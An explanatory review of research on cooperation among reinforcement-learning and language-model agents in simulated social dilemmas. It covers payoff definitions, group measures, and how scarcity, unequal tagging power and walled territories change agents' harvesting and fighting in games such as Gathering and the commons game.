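# Experiments on Cooperation Among Learning Agents When Resources, Strength or Dependence Change

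## What do these experiments test, and how is cooperation measured?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all of them do worse if everyone does so. For example, each crew fishing a lake earns more by landing another ton, but if every crew does this, the lake runs out of fish. Social scientists and biologists have used simple games of this kind for decades to study when people and animals cooperate. Over roughly the past ten years, computer scientists have put artificial agents into such games, first programs that learn by trial and error and later language models that receive the rules as text.

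Some of these experiments test what happens to cooperation when a resource shrinks, one agent becomes stronger than the others, or the agents stop needing each other. To tell whether cooperation survived, researchers need a definition of cooperation that fits a simulation in which each agent makes many small moves, and a way to measure it.

### The payoffs that make a dilemma

The usual definition starts from the smallest case: two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects, once. Four payoffs describe the game. R is what each player earns when both cooperate, and P what each earns when both defect. If only one of them defects, the defector earns T (for temptation) and the cooperator earns S (for sucker). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma when it meets four conditions:

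- R > P: mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation pays more than cooperating alone.
- 2R > T + S: two players who always cooperate earn more than two who take turns exploiting each other.
- T > R or P > S, or both.

The last condition gives players a reason to defect. If T > R, a player who faces a cooperator earns more by defecting, which the literature calls greed. If P > S, a player who faces a defector earns less by cooperating, which it calls fear. Both terms refer to differences between payoffs, and *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* states that it does not use them to mean emotions or thought processes.

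The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4. It meets every condition: 3 > 1, 3 > 0, 6 > 4, and both halves of the last one, since 4 > 3 and 1 > 0. Defecting scores one point more whatever the other player does, so two players who follow their own interest get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Two other standard games, Chicken and Stag Hunt, each have only one of the two motives to defect.

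| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

A player who is sure that the partner will cooperate has no reason to defect in Stag Hunt, but still gets a higher payoff by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

For groups of more than two players, two curves replace the four payoffs of the two-player matrix. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test environments, plots the average payoff of a cooperator and that of a defector against the number of other players who cooperate. Where the defectors' curve is higher, a player does better by defecting, even though a group of cooperators earns more per head than a group of defectors. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) used the same kind of plot, called a Schelling diagram, in *A multi-agent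 reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, because the two-player matrix could not describe their groups of twelve.

### How the learning agents work

The agents in the 2017 experiments learn by reinforcement learning. Each agent starts by acting at random, receives a number (the reward) after each step, and gradually shifts towards the actions that led to more reward. It learns a policy, a rule that selects an action based on what the agent observes.

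Leibo and colleagues used a common form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. A small neural network estimates how much long-run reward will follow each available action, given what the agent observes. After each step, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of its highest estimate for any action in the new situation. In their experiments, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99, so an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now. An agent can therefore learn to accept a delay, such as the time it takes to drive off a rival, if enough apples follow.

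The setting is a Markov game. Each state specifies where every agent stands and which apples are ripe. At each step, every agent sees part of the current state and picks an action. The agents' combined actions, sometimes together with chance, determine the next state and each agent's reward. The two-by-two games in the table are Markov games with a single state that both players see in full.

Most of these agents are independent learners. Each one adjusts its policy to its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment, without reasoning about what they are learning. This keeps the computation manageable, but the environment changes as the other agents learn. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) write in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that this simultaneous adaptation often leads to mutual defection unless someone modifies the rewards. Independent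 learners cooperate when cooperation was rewarded during training, so their cooperation probably depends on the conditions that made it rewarding.

### Cooperation as a property of a policy

Leibo and colleagues label whole policies as cooperative or defecting, because no single move in a game of a thousand steps amounts to cooperation. Walking towards an apple, for example, can be part of a peaceful policy or an aggressive one. They call this kind of game a sequential social dilemma.

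The researcher first picks a behaviour that the simulation can count. In Gathering, a game in which two agents collect apples and can temporarily remove each other from play with a tagging beam, the behaviour is how often an agent fires the beam while both agents are active. The researcher then sets two thresholds, and classes policies below the lower one as cooperators and policies above the upper one as defectors. Policies in between fall in neither group, since cooperativeness in such games comes in degrees.

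Researchers then play the policies against each other. The average total reward when two cooperators meet is an estimate of R. Two defectors yield P, and a mixed pair yields S for the cooperator and T for the defector. These four averages form an empirical payoff matrix. If they satisfy the conditions above, the Markov game is a sequential social dilemma with respect to those two sets of policies. In an invented example, two peaceful policies collect 300 apples each, two aggressive ones collect 200 each, and in a mixed match the aggressor gets 350 and the victim 100. Then R = 300, P = 200, S = 100 and T = 350. All the conditions hold, and greed and fear are both positive, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma even though its designers didn't specify those payoffs.

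*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) still uses this definition, with the same thresholds. The definition can be hard to apply in practice. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of the method, points out that each cell is an average over noisy simulation runs and carries some error, so a narrow inequality may be due to chance.

Policies can also be sorted into cooperators and defectors more loosely than the definition suggests. For their own matrices, Leibo and colleagues classed policies as cooperators if they had trained where apples were plentiful and a tagged agent soon returned, and as defectors if they had trained where apples were scarce and a tagged agent stayed out for long. Beam use did differ between these environments in the expected direction, but the label "defector" still reflects an agent's training conditions as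 much as its conduct. The matrix also leaves out how hard each policy is to learn. Tagging a moving rival takes aim, whereas collecting apples peacefully hardly depends on the rival, so a learner may fail to defect simply because it never learned the skill.

### Four measures for a group

Perolat and colleagues observed that no single number can track how a group is doing when its members have partly conflicting interests, and proposed four measures. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish.

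Efficiency is the total reward of all agents, which their formula divides by the number of steps.

Sustainability is the average time at which rewards arrive. If a group harvests steadily through an episode of 1,000 steps, the average is about 500. If it harvests steadily but uses up the stock by step 200, the average is about 100. A group that collected nothing until the last hundred steps would score about 950, so *Fairness over Equality* (2026) is not quite right to describe the same formula as a measure of how evenly rewards spread over time.

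Peace is the average number of agents in play, meaning those not in time-out after being tagged. A group of twelve agents scores 12 if nobody is ever tagged, and 9 if each agent spends a quarter of the episode in time-out.

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. With N agents and Gᵢ for the total reward of agent i,

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Gᵢ − Gⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Gᵢ).

Suppose four agents collect 6, 2, 2 and 2 apples. The first agent has 4 more than each of the other three, so the differences between pairs add up to 12. The formula counts every pair twice, which makes the numerator 24. The denominator is twice the number of agents times the total number of apples, or 2 × 4 × 12 = 96. Equality is therefore 1 − 24/96 = 0.75. It would be 1 if each agent had collected 3 apples, and 1 − 72/96 = 0.25 if one agent had taken all 12. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference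 Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) gives equality as 0 when one agent monopolises all rewards, but under the formula of Perolat and colleagues it is 1/N for N agents, which is close to 0 only in large groups.

Each measure can mislead on its own. Equality doesn't depend on the size of the harvest, so a group whose members all do equally badly scores 1. Tagging lowers peace, but it also takes harvesters out of the field, which may give the stock time to recover, so sustainability can rise while the agents fight. Group averages don't show what each agent did, which matters when some agents are stronger than others. *Fairness over Equality* therefore reports its measures separately for each type of agent.

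### Language models as players

A language-model agent's behaviour is largely formed before the game begins, because the model has already learned from large amounts of text and usually from further tuning. The experimenter describes the rules and the agent's role in a prompt, and the model answers with a choice. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses *GovSim*, a simulation in which five such agents share a renewable resource. It defines an agent's policy as the combined result of the language model and the surrounding program that gives it instructions and takes it through each phase of the game. Changing either the model or the prompt therefore changes the policy.

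Playing does not retrain the model, but its choices can still change from round to round because its input includes the record of earlier rounds and conversations. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) argues that a frozen model reacts to a changing balance in its context, but its experience does not update its policy. The paper also argues that cooperation is a problem only for parties with something to lose, which a text predictor is not. The payoff definition does not require agents to have interests of their own, since a researcher can count how often they overfish either way. The objection is stronger when applied to explanations of the result, because restraint may reflect how people in the training text talk about shared resources and have little to do with the game's payoffs.

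Piatti and colleagues adapted several earlier measures. Survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasts all twelve months. They kept the formula for equality but redefined efficiency as the harvest divided by the largest sustainable harvest. Their lake holds 100 tons of fish, and the remaining stock doubles every month up to that limit, so the group can sustainably take 50 tons a month, or 600 in a year. Agents who empty the lake in the first month get 100 tons, an efficiency of 16.7 percent. Groups of Claude 3 Haiku, a small model of that period, lost the resource after one month in every run but still scored 91 out of 100 on equality. The survival rate is also coarse, because with five runs of a scenario, each run changes it by 20 percentage points.

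### Scarcity, power and dependence

Scarcity means that the resource is smaller, regrows more slowly or has to meet greater needs. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues made apples take longer to reappear. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which language-model agents both spend and earn energy by doing jobs, cut the available jobs from 12 to 6 per round.

Power asymmetry is a lasting difference in what agents can do, take, know or earn. Perolat and colleagues gave one agent out of twelve the ability to tag. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, made one language-model agent dominant through the order of moves and the right to extract. A "king" acts after the other three agents, sees what they took, and may take everything that remains. Borah avoided describing the agents by age, income or personality, so that their behavior would result from the rules rather than from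 stereotypes about powerful people.

Dependence is how much an agent's own return falls if its partner stops cooperating or leaves. Leibo and colleagues varied it in Wolfpack, where two wolves hunt one prey, by changing how much more reward a wolf gets from a joint capture than from a lone one. If a joint capture gives each wolf five times as much, a wolf that loses its partner gets four fifths less reward per capture. They also varied how near the partner has to be to share in the reward.

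Any of these changes may alter the dilemma. When apples reappear faster than one agent can collect them, agents have no temptation to defect because removing a rival gains them nothing. A king with no limit on extraction has a larger temptation payoff (T) than an ordinary member. If selfish behaviour increases after such a change, it could mean that agents failed to maintain cooperation under pressure, or only that the game's incentives are now different. Recomputing the payoff matrix under each condition helps distinguish these explanations. Reward changes that preserve the inequalities that define the dilemma, such as multiplying every payoff by ten, avoid this problem.

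### Was cooperation lost, or did it never form?

The answer depends on how the experimenter introduces the change, and researchers use three designs.

In a retraining design, such as the Gathering and Wolfpack experiments, new agents learn from scratch under each condition. Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps at each level of scarcity and compared the resulting policies. Agents trained under scarcity used the beam more, but they had never experienced abundance, so they had no earlier cooperation to give up. The comparison shows which behaviour agents learn in each environment, but it cannot show that cooperation broke down.

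A fixed-agent design places the same policy in each condition. Experiments with language models do this almost by default, since the model stays the same while the prompt and the rules change. Borah put identical models into games with and without a dominant agent. If a model preserves the resource among equals but destroys it when it is the dominant agent, training cannot explain the difference. This is a loss of cooperation in a limited sense, because each run starts afresh and a group that starts with a dominant agent has not cooperated before.

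Researchers can also apply the fixed-agent design to learners by freezing their policies after training and giving them new partners. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) matched cooperators that had trained alongside learning defectors with defectors that behave at random. An index of how tightly the agents cluster rose to 11.0 but stayed well below the comparison value of 24.7. Because the learned defectors were gone, the remaining gap had to come from what the cooperators had learned.

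In a within-run design, conditions change for agents that are already playing together. This is the most direct test, because cooperation has been measured before the change. Piatti and colleagues let four agents manage a resource for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit. Altmann and colleagues varied the rewards over 4,000 rounds of training. One method they tested, MATE, has agents reward each other with tokens of fixed value. To guarantee cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = −1, P = −2, S = −3 and T = 0, the token must be worth at least the larger of P − S and (T − R)/3, which is 1. If the payoffs are multiplied by ten, the dilemma is unchanged but the token must be worth at least 10. In most of their tests, agents using MATE cooperated less once rewards varied. When an oscillating schedule reduced cooperation, cooperation did not recover under MATE,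 but it did under their own method, which ties the incentive to current differences in reward. That schedule briefly takes rewards close to zero, where the dilemma disappears, so the failure to recover is better evidence of lost cooperation than the dip.

An experiment that changes conditions during a run also needs a parallel run without the change, because behaviour drifts on its own. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, where twelve learners harvest regrowing apples, the harvest fell to less than half its starting level during training and later recovered, although the rules stayed constant. Language models also drifted in an eight-round simulation by Downes and colleagues, in which one set of agents received a description of payoffs that had no consequences. In the last round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 17.7 units more than its mid-game average, and Llama 4 Maverick took 9.2 more.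 This was not strictly defection, because one agent's withdrawals could not hurt another, but an experimenter who had introduced scarcity in round eight could easily have attributed the increase to scarcity.

When cooperation among learning agents falls after the change, the old policy may have failed immediately in the new conditions, or it may have kept working for a while until further learning replaced it. A researcher can tell which happened by freezing some agents at the moment of the change and letting the others continue to learn.

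## Does scarcity make reinforcement learners turn on each other?

Leibo and colleagues designed the game Gathering partly to find out whether conflict would emerge among learning agents when food was scarce. Agents that learned the game with slow-growing apples fired at each other more than agents that learned it with fast-growing ones. How much we can conclude from this about scarcity and cooperation depends on why the agents fired and on what they had learned before apples were scarce.

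### The Gathering experiment

Two agents move around a small grid. At each step an agent can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. It sees its surroundings as a coloured image reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

An agent that steps onto an apple earns a reward of 1. The apple then disappears and returns after a fixed number of frames, N_apple. Two hits from the beam remove an agent from the game for another fixed period, N_tagged. Neither agent gains or loses reward when this happens, so the only benefit of tagging a rival is time alone with the apples.

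Leibo and colleagues varied both N_apple and N_tagged. A higher N_apple makes apples scarcer. They called N_tagged the cost of conflict, but it penalizes only the victim, and a longer removal gives the attacker more time alone. They trained agents at each combination for 40 million steps, equivalent to 40,000 episodes. They counted beam use only while both agents were in play, because an agent that had just removed its rival would have nobody to shoot at and would otherwise seem peaceful.

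Agents fired their beams more often when apples returned slowly or removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When beam use changed later, it almost always increased.

### Why agents learn to fire a beam that earns nothing

At the start of training, an agent picks its actions at random, so it fires about once every eight steps. Occasionally, it hits its rival twice by chance. The rival disappears, and the agent collects more apples than usual over the following steps.

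Q-learning turns this accident into a habit. The agent first learns to value situations without a rival more highly, because they lead to more apples. Its estimate for any action includes the value of the situation that follows, so its estimate for the second hit rises next, then for the first hit, and eventually for turning to face the rival. After enough repetitions, the agent seeks out its rival and shoots, although it has never received a reward for shooting.

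An agent learns to attack only if the extra apples it gains outweigh those it misses while aiming. Suppose an agent can collect at most one apple every five steps, two agents share the apples equally, and an attack takes ten steps in which the attacker collects nothing. These numbers are invented to illustrate how regrowth and removal time interact.

| Apples returning per step | Length of removal | Extra apples while the rival is away | Apples missed during the attack |
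|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25 steps | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 25 steps | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 steps | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With 0.4 apples per step, both agents collect as fast as they can, so neither gains by removing the other. With 0.1 apples per step, each agent gets 0.05 when they share and 0.1 when alone, so an attacker gains 0.05 apples for each step its rival is away. The attack is worthwhile if the rival stays away for 25 steps, but not if it returns after 5.

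Scarcity may also raise beam use because an agent with no ripe apple nearby loses nothing by firing, so some of the extra shots may be idle. Idle firing does not explain why longer removal also raised beam use, because the measure excludes the time when one agent is away. The effect of removal time is therefore better evidence that agents had learned to fire to get time alone with the apples.

### Greed and fear in the payoffs

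Leibo and colleagues played peaceful and aggressive policies against each other at each combination of regrowth and removal time to find out which combinations were social dilemmas. Some were not, either because two peaceful agents earned no more than two aggressive ones or because neither greed nor fear gave agents a reason to defect. Most of the rest were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which agents had both motives.

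Greed comes from the chance to remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples. Fear comes from the prospect of earning less by not fighting back against an aggressive rival. Two aggressive agents typically take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone in the field. A peaceful agent never gets that time against an aggressive one, because it does not try to tag its rival.

Even in these settings, scarcity did not make the fighting worthwhile for the pair, since two peaceful agents would each have collected more apples.

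### Foresight, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied the learners while keeping the game the same. Agents that discounted future rewards less fired more. An attacking agent misses apples right away and gains extra ones later, so an agent that discounts more gives the gain less weight. In the second row of the table, an agent with the experiment's default discount factor of 0.99 per step would value the extra apples at about 1.0 and the missed ones at about 0.48. With a factor of 0.9, the values would be about 0.16 and 0.33, and the attack would no longer be worthwhile.

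In Gathering, the aggressive policy requires patience, whereas in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma patience usually helps cooperation because a patient player has more to lose from retaliation. But when apples were very abundant, even the most patient agents did not learn to attack, because they had nothing to gain from it.

Storing more experience had the opposite effect. Each agent learns from a store of its recent steps, 100,000 by default, and agents with a store of one million fired less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra experience improves an agent's dodging more than its aim, so attacks succeed less often. A larger store also keeps old steps for longer, which slows an agent's adjustment to its rival's current behavior, and the comparison cannot separate this effect from the first.

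Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) report in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for general readers, that this was true at every level of scarcity. Leibo and colleagues attribute the link between network size and aggression to the difficulty of aiming at a moving rival. Larger networks do not always make agents more aggressive, however. In Wolfpack, the hunting game, cooperation is the harder skill, and agents with larger networks cooperated more.

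*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) also links aggression to ability. Its simulated agents evolve by mutation and selection instead of learning from rewards, and those that can see their surroundings evolve better attacking behaviour than those that cannot. Attacking serves a different purpose than in Gathering, because an agent can eat the resources its victim leaves behind. Still, both experiments suggest that some agents are peaceful because they lack the skill to attack. The evidence from Gathering is indirect, since beam use counts shots, not hits.

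### Did peaceful agents become aggressive?

The aggressive agents in the experiment learned under scarcity from the start, though accounts often make it sound as if they were peaceful until food ran short. Fortune (2017) reported that agents tended to coexist peacefully with plenty of resources, and described what changed "when apples became scarce". The researchers' own summary uses a similar phrase, "as the number of apples is reduced".

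The later rises in beam use are not evidence of a breakdown either. Regrowth time stayed constant during them, so a new shortage cannot have caused them. More likely, the agents were getting better at aiming, or were responding to a rival whose aim was improving.

The matches used to build the payoff matrix come closer to a test. In these matches, policies trained in abundance played scarcer versions of the game for one episode at a time. Leibo and colleagues reported the rewards, but not whether the peaceful policies fired more often. Firing rates would have shown how trained cooperators first react to scarcity, and further training under the new conditions would have shown whether they learn to fire more.

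*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) found something similar, although it used evolved agents and did not measure attacks. When foragers that already used their resources sustainably were allowed to reproduce, new agents appeared after 20 steps and competed for the food. On average, each agent ate significantly more than in runs without reproduction. After this initial rush, the group slowed down again, and its members spread out and stayed close to food without eating it. Competition therefore weakened the foragers' restraint only temporarily, and because crowding caused that competition, the result may not apply to a resource that regrows more slowly.

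### Later experiments with scarcity

Direct replications of the scarcity result are hard to find because later researchers have mostly used Gathering to test new training methods and kept its settings fixed. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), apples return after 40 frames and tagged agents after 20. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), where language models write the agents' policies as programs, both return after 25 steps. Neither paper can show whether scarcer apples would change the agents' behavior.

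The name "Gathering" can also mislead, because papers use it for different games. In the original game, apples return on a timer no matter how many the agents take. In the version used in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, so the agents' own harvesting can make food scarce, as in the commons game of Perolat and colleagues.

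*Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) reports the closest match to the original result, in a game called Survivor. An agent gains 5 points for food, loses 1 for dying and loses 0.1 for attacking another agent. With 225 agents on the map, the agents learned to gather food and did not kill each other. With 630, those close to the food rushed to it, while those further away started killing others. This fits the pattern in Gathering, even though attacks carried a penalty in Survivor. But agents that attacked as a group earned a reward of 1, and a crowded map offers more chances to form a group, so crowding may have increased the killing even if food was not the reason. The evidence is also limited to a description and snapshots of the learned behaviour, with no count of attacks.

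Agents in other games with limited food also become aggressive, but those games have no version with plentiful food for comparison. In *MAgent* (2017), a platform for simulating large numbers of agents, trained agents first rushed to the food and then tried to kill each other when they came close.

The same shortage can lead to very different amounts of fighting, depending on how the agents learn. *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared learning methods under constant scarcity, with 20 agents and 12 pieces of food. Agents trained with the kind of Q-learning used in Gathering made 7.35 attacks on average in test runs, against 1.14 for agents trained with the paper's own method. The less aggressive agents also received higher rewards (0.66 against 0.24), even though a successful attack was rewarded more than food.

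Scarcity can make agents avoid each other when they cannot attack. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) simulated prey that eat food items and predators that hunt them. Each newborn learns its behaviour from scratch by reinforcement learning, but inherits the weights that determine what it finds rewarding. One weight sets how much reward a prey agent gains or loses when it sees another prey agent nearby. When food was less plentiful, this weight evolved towards more negative values. In a run with the standard food supply, a lineage of prey in which the weight was mostly negative lived in smaller groups and spent more time alone. Scarcity acted here over generations by changing the rewards that agents learn from, whereas the reward for an apple in Gathering was always 1.

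Scarcity can also make learning harmful to the group. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied populations of language-model agents that decide at each step whether to try to use a shared resource, without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there are. When the resource was scarce, individual reinforcement learning increased overload. When the resource was abundant, it helped bring overload close to zero. Overload happens whenever too many agents try to use the resource at once, so it can occur without any hostility between them.

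Even without attacks or overload, abundance may not be enough to make restraint unnecessary. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, trained groups of up to 64 agents to fish from a shared stock and varied the size at which the stock settles if nobody fishes. Above a certain size, the agents cannot exhaust the stock even if all of them fish as hard as they can. With N agents, a growth rate r and a maximum effort of 1 per agent, their equations put this limit at

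N / (2(1 − e⁻ʳ)).

For ten agents and a growth rate of 1, the limit is about 7.9 units. A stock that would settle at 8 units without fishing therefore survives constant fishing at full effort, but it shrinks to about 0.4 units and yields very little. As the unfished stock level rises, holding back remains beneficial well after collapse stops being a risk. In Gathering, by contrast, very fast regrowth removed any reason to fight.

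Danassis and colleagues also let the agents observe an arbitrary shared signal, such as the date, which they could use to take turns. With the signal, groups kept the fish stock alive across a range of conditions that was 46 percent wider on average. Some groups had therefore failed under scarcity because they could not coordinate their fishing, even though their members had no way to attack each other.

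## What happens when some learners can shut others out of a shared resource?

In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, unlike in Gathering, learners can cause their own shortage by harvesting too much. The researchers made it easier for some learners to keep others away from the apples, first by giving only one agent a tagging beam and later by putting walls around parts of the map. The agents that shut others out harvested more carefully, but they also took a larger share.

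### How a patch of apples runs out

Twelve agents move around a map with clusters of apples. Rewards and episode length are the same as in Gathering, but a single hit from the tagging beam removes an agent for 25 steps.

The chance that an apple grows back on an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The chance per step is 0.1 with five or more apples, 0.05 with three or four, 0.01 with one or two, and 0 with none. If agents take every apple in a patch, none grow back there until the next episode.

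Take an invented patch of five apples in the shape of a plus sign, far from any other apples. Every spot is within two squares of the other four, so the patch recovers at these rates:

| Apples left | Chance of regrowth per empty spot | New apples per step, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that always leaves three apples can pick a new one about every ten steps, or nearly 100 in an episode, while an agent that strips the patch gets five. Taking the last apple gives the same reward as taking any other, but it ends all regrowth.

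An agent with the patch to itself does better by waiting than by eating the last three apples. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a supply of 0.1 apples per step is worth about 10 apples now. If four agents split the new apples equally, each share is worth only about 2.5, so an agent gains by grabbing the last three if it can. With twelve agents, a share is worth about 0.8. An agent that holds back also risks losing those three to someone else.

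To test whether a learner can show restraint at all, Perolat and colleagues trained one agent alone on a small map, where an agent moving at random sometimes eats every apple. The trained agent's harvest rose steadily during training, and it came close to learning the best possible route. The learning method therefore does not by itself prevent sustainable harvesting.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

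In the first of three training phases, twelve agents on a large open map moved almost at random and ate whatever apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful throughout each episode, and the group's harvest was close to the highest it would reach. The agents gradually learned to head for dense patches and to stop tagging, which brought no benefit while food was abundant.

The stock of apples began to collapse at about episode 900, because all twelve agents had become good at finding apples and harvested them too fast for the patches to recover. At the worst point, they ate the last apples about halfway through an episode and collected less than half as many as when they acted at random. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in this game, where random agents typically score higher than agents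 that have begun to learn.

This collapse happened because the agents got better at collecting apples, not because they stopped cooperating. Early on, they left apples on the ground because they were bad at collecting them, and there is no sign that they had learned restraint.

The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500, as tagging spread. Agents first learned to tag rivals when apples were very scarce, which let them take apples the rivals would otherwise have eaten. They later learned to tag when apples were more plentiful too. Peace, the average number of agents in play, fell steadily. Efficiency and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their original levels.

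Perolat and colleagues explain this by the number of agents harvesting at once. An agent that is tagged 20 times in an episode misses 500 of its 1,000 steps. If all twelve agents are tagged that often, only six are harvesting at a time on average, and the patches have longer to regrow. This doesn't require any agent to learn to conserve the apples, because each one tags others to get more for itself.

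In another experiment without the tagging action, agents frequently used up their apples before the end of the episode, and sustainability ended considerably lower. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove that having fewer harvesters was the only cause. Without tagging, agents also can't guard a patch, and guarding may itself protect apples. Testing a smaller group without tagging would have separated the two effects.

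The order of events is also evidence on whether scarcity makes peaceful agents aggressive, a question the Gathering experiment left open. Here the same agents stopped tagging, then resumed when food ran short. They kept learning throughout, so better aim may have contributed, but they did begin tagging in the scarcest situations. Fighting continued when apples became plentiful again, since they were plentiful partly because so many agents were in time-out.

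### One agent with the power to tag

In the next experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. This agent learned to hold a territory. It stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, drove them away with its beam, and collected more apples per episode than they did. It generally kept a healthy stock of apples there, while the other eleven depleted the rest of the map.

The tagger had good reason to leave apples on the ground because, unlike the other agents, it could expect to eat most of the new ones itself. In the invented patch, it would be like the lone agent, for whom waiting is worth 10 apples.

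The eleven agents outside the tagger's territory would probably have overharvested even without it, since agents also used up their apples when nobody could tag. The tagger may still have made things worse by crowding the eleven into a smaller area. Measuring this would require comparing their harvest with that of agents in a group without a tagger.

The agents' power was also unequal from the start of training, so, as with scarcity in Gathering, they had no earlier cooperation to lose. Unequal power can also lead to conflict instead of a peaceful territory. In *Fairness over Equality*, where some agents had wider beams than others in a similar game called Harvest, independent learners ended up defecting and tagging each other, and the wide-beam agents tagged more effectively.

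### Why everyone tags when fewer taggers would be better

Perolat and colleagues used Schelling diagrams to compare a policy that tags with one that does not, in groups with different numbers of non-taggers.

After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers in every mixture. Tagging was therefore a dominant choice, meaning an agent was better off with the tagging policy whatever the others did. The only stable outcome was for all twelve agents to tag. Average reward across the group was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers, but that mixture would not last because each of the seven could earn more by switching to tagging.

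The best mix probably includes some taggers, because they limit the number of harvesters, and some non-taggers, because agents that are fighting or in time-out collect nothing.

The incentives changed during training. After 500 episodes, when one agent switched from tagging to not tagging, all the others earned less, whether or not they tagged. After 3,000 episodes, once there were more than five non-taggers, a further switch raised the rewards of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the non-taggers. One likely reason is that fewer agents were tagging the taggers, while the non-taggers had to share the unguarded apples with another agent.

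Tagging would be the same as defection only if a group of twelve non-taggers earned more than a group of twelve taggers, and these diagrams do not show that. The peak at seven non-taggers shows only that having some non-taggers is better for the group than having none. The low sustainability in the experiment without tagging is a reason to doubt that having twelve would also be better than having none.

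### Walls and lasting inequality

The single tagger owed its advantage to the experimenters. To see whether exclusion would also produce inequality among agents with equal abilities, Perolat and colleagues let all twelve tag and changed the map instead. They compared four maps:

| Map | Apples | Did the early leader keep its advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Walled regions, one entrance each | Same density in every region | For a time |
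| Walled regions, one entrance each | Denser in one region | Yes, lastingly |
| Walled regions, three entrances each | Same density in every region | No advantage |
| No walls | Same density throughout | No advantage |

The early leader was the agent that earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes. Rewards were more unequal on maps where agents could guard a region at a single entrance. The first agent to learn this could take most of the rewards for a long time.

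When all regions were equally rich, the slower learners eventually caught up with the leader, probably because they could take over a region just as good. They never caught up on the map with one denser region, where apples also grew back faster because regrowth depends on how many are nearby. A small lead in learning became a lasting difference in power on that map, probably because no other region was as good.

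However, walls do not always lead self-interested learners to protect the apples. *SocialJax* includes an open map of the commons game, a map with two rooms that have one entrance each, and a map whose rooms have two entrances each. Self-interested learners scored 67, 71 and 69 on these maps, while learners that all received the group's total reward scored 420, 338 and 342. On average, the self-interested groups left fewer than two apples on the map, and the groups with a shared reward left about 18 to 24.

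The contrast with the earlier experiment could have several causes. Apples regrow more slowly in *SocialJax*, with a chance per step of 0.025 when three or more apples are nearby, 0.005 with two and 0.001 with one. The learning method also differs, and in the main training runs all agents share one neural network. Sharing a network may make it harder for one agent to claim a room while the others learn to stay out.

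Walls did help once agents had a small stake in each other's success. In one set of runs, each agent gave away part of its reward, so another agent's apple was worth a quarter as much to it as its own. The score rose only slightly on the open map, from 67 to 70, but rose from 69 to 136 in the rooms with two entrances and from 71 to 191 in those with one.

Part of the reason may be that walls limit the damage a single agent can do, even if no agent guards the entrance. On the open map, one defector severely reduced the others' rewards by eating the last apple in patch after patch. With two single-entrance rooms, it took more than one defector to do similar harm, because a defector that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

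### Does exclusion count as cooperation?

The answer depends on whether cooperation means a healthy stock or restraint towards others. The sustainability measure cannot tell these apart.

Johanson and colleagues use the political economist Elinor Ostrom's classification of resources to explain what exclusion changes. A resource is common-pool if people can't easily keep others from using it and whatever one person takes is no longer there for the rest. If an owner can keep others out, the resource becomes a private good. The owner then suffers the full loss from overharvesting and has a selfish reason to avoid it.

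By this reasoning, the single tagger did not learn to cooperate. It removed the dilemma only from its own part of the map, by keeping other agents out, and those agents got little benefit from the apples it saved. It showed the same kind of restraint as the agent trained alone, which had nobody to cooperate with.

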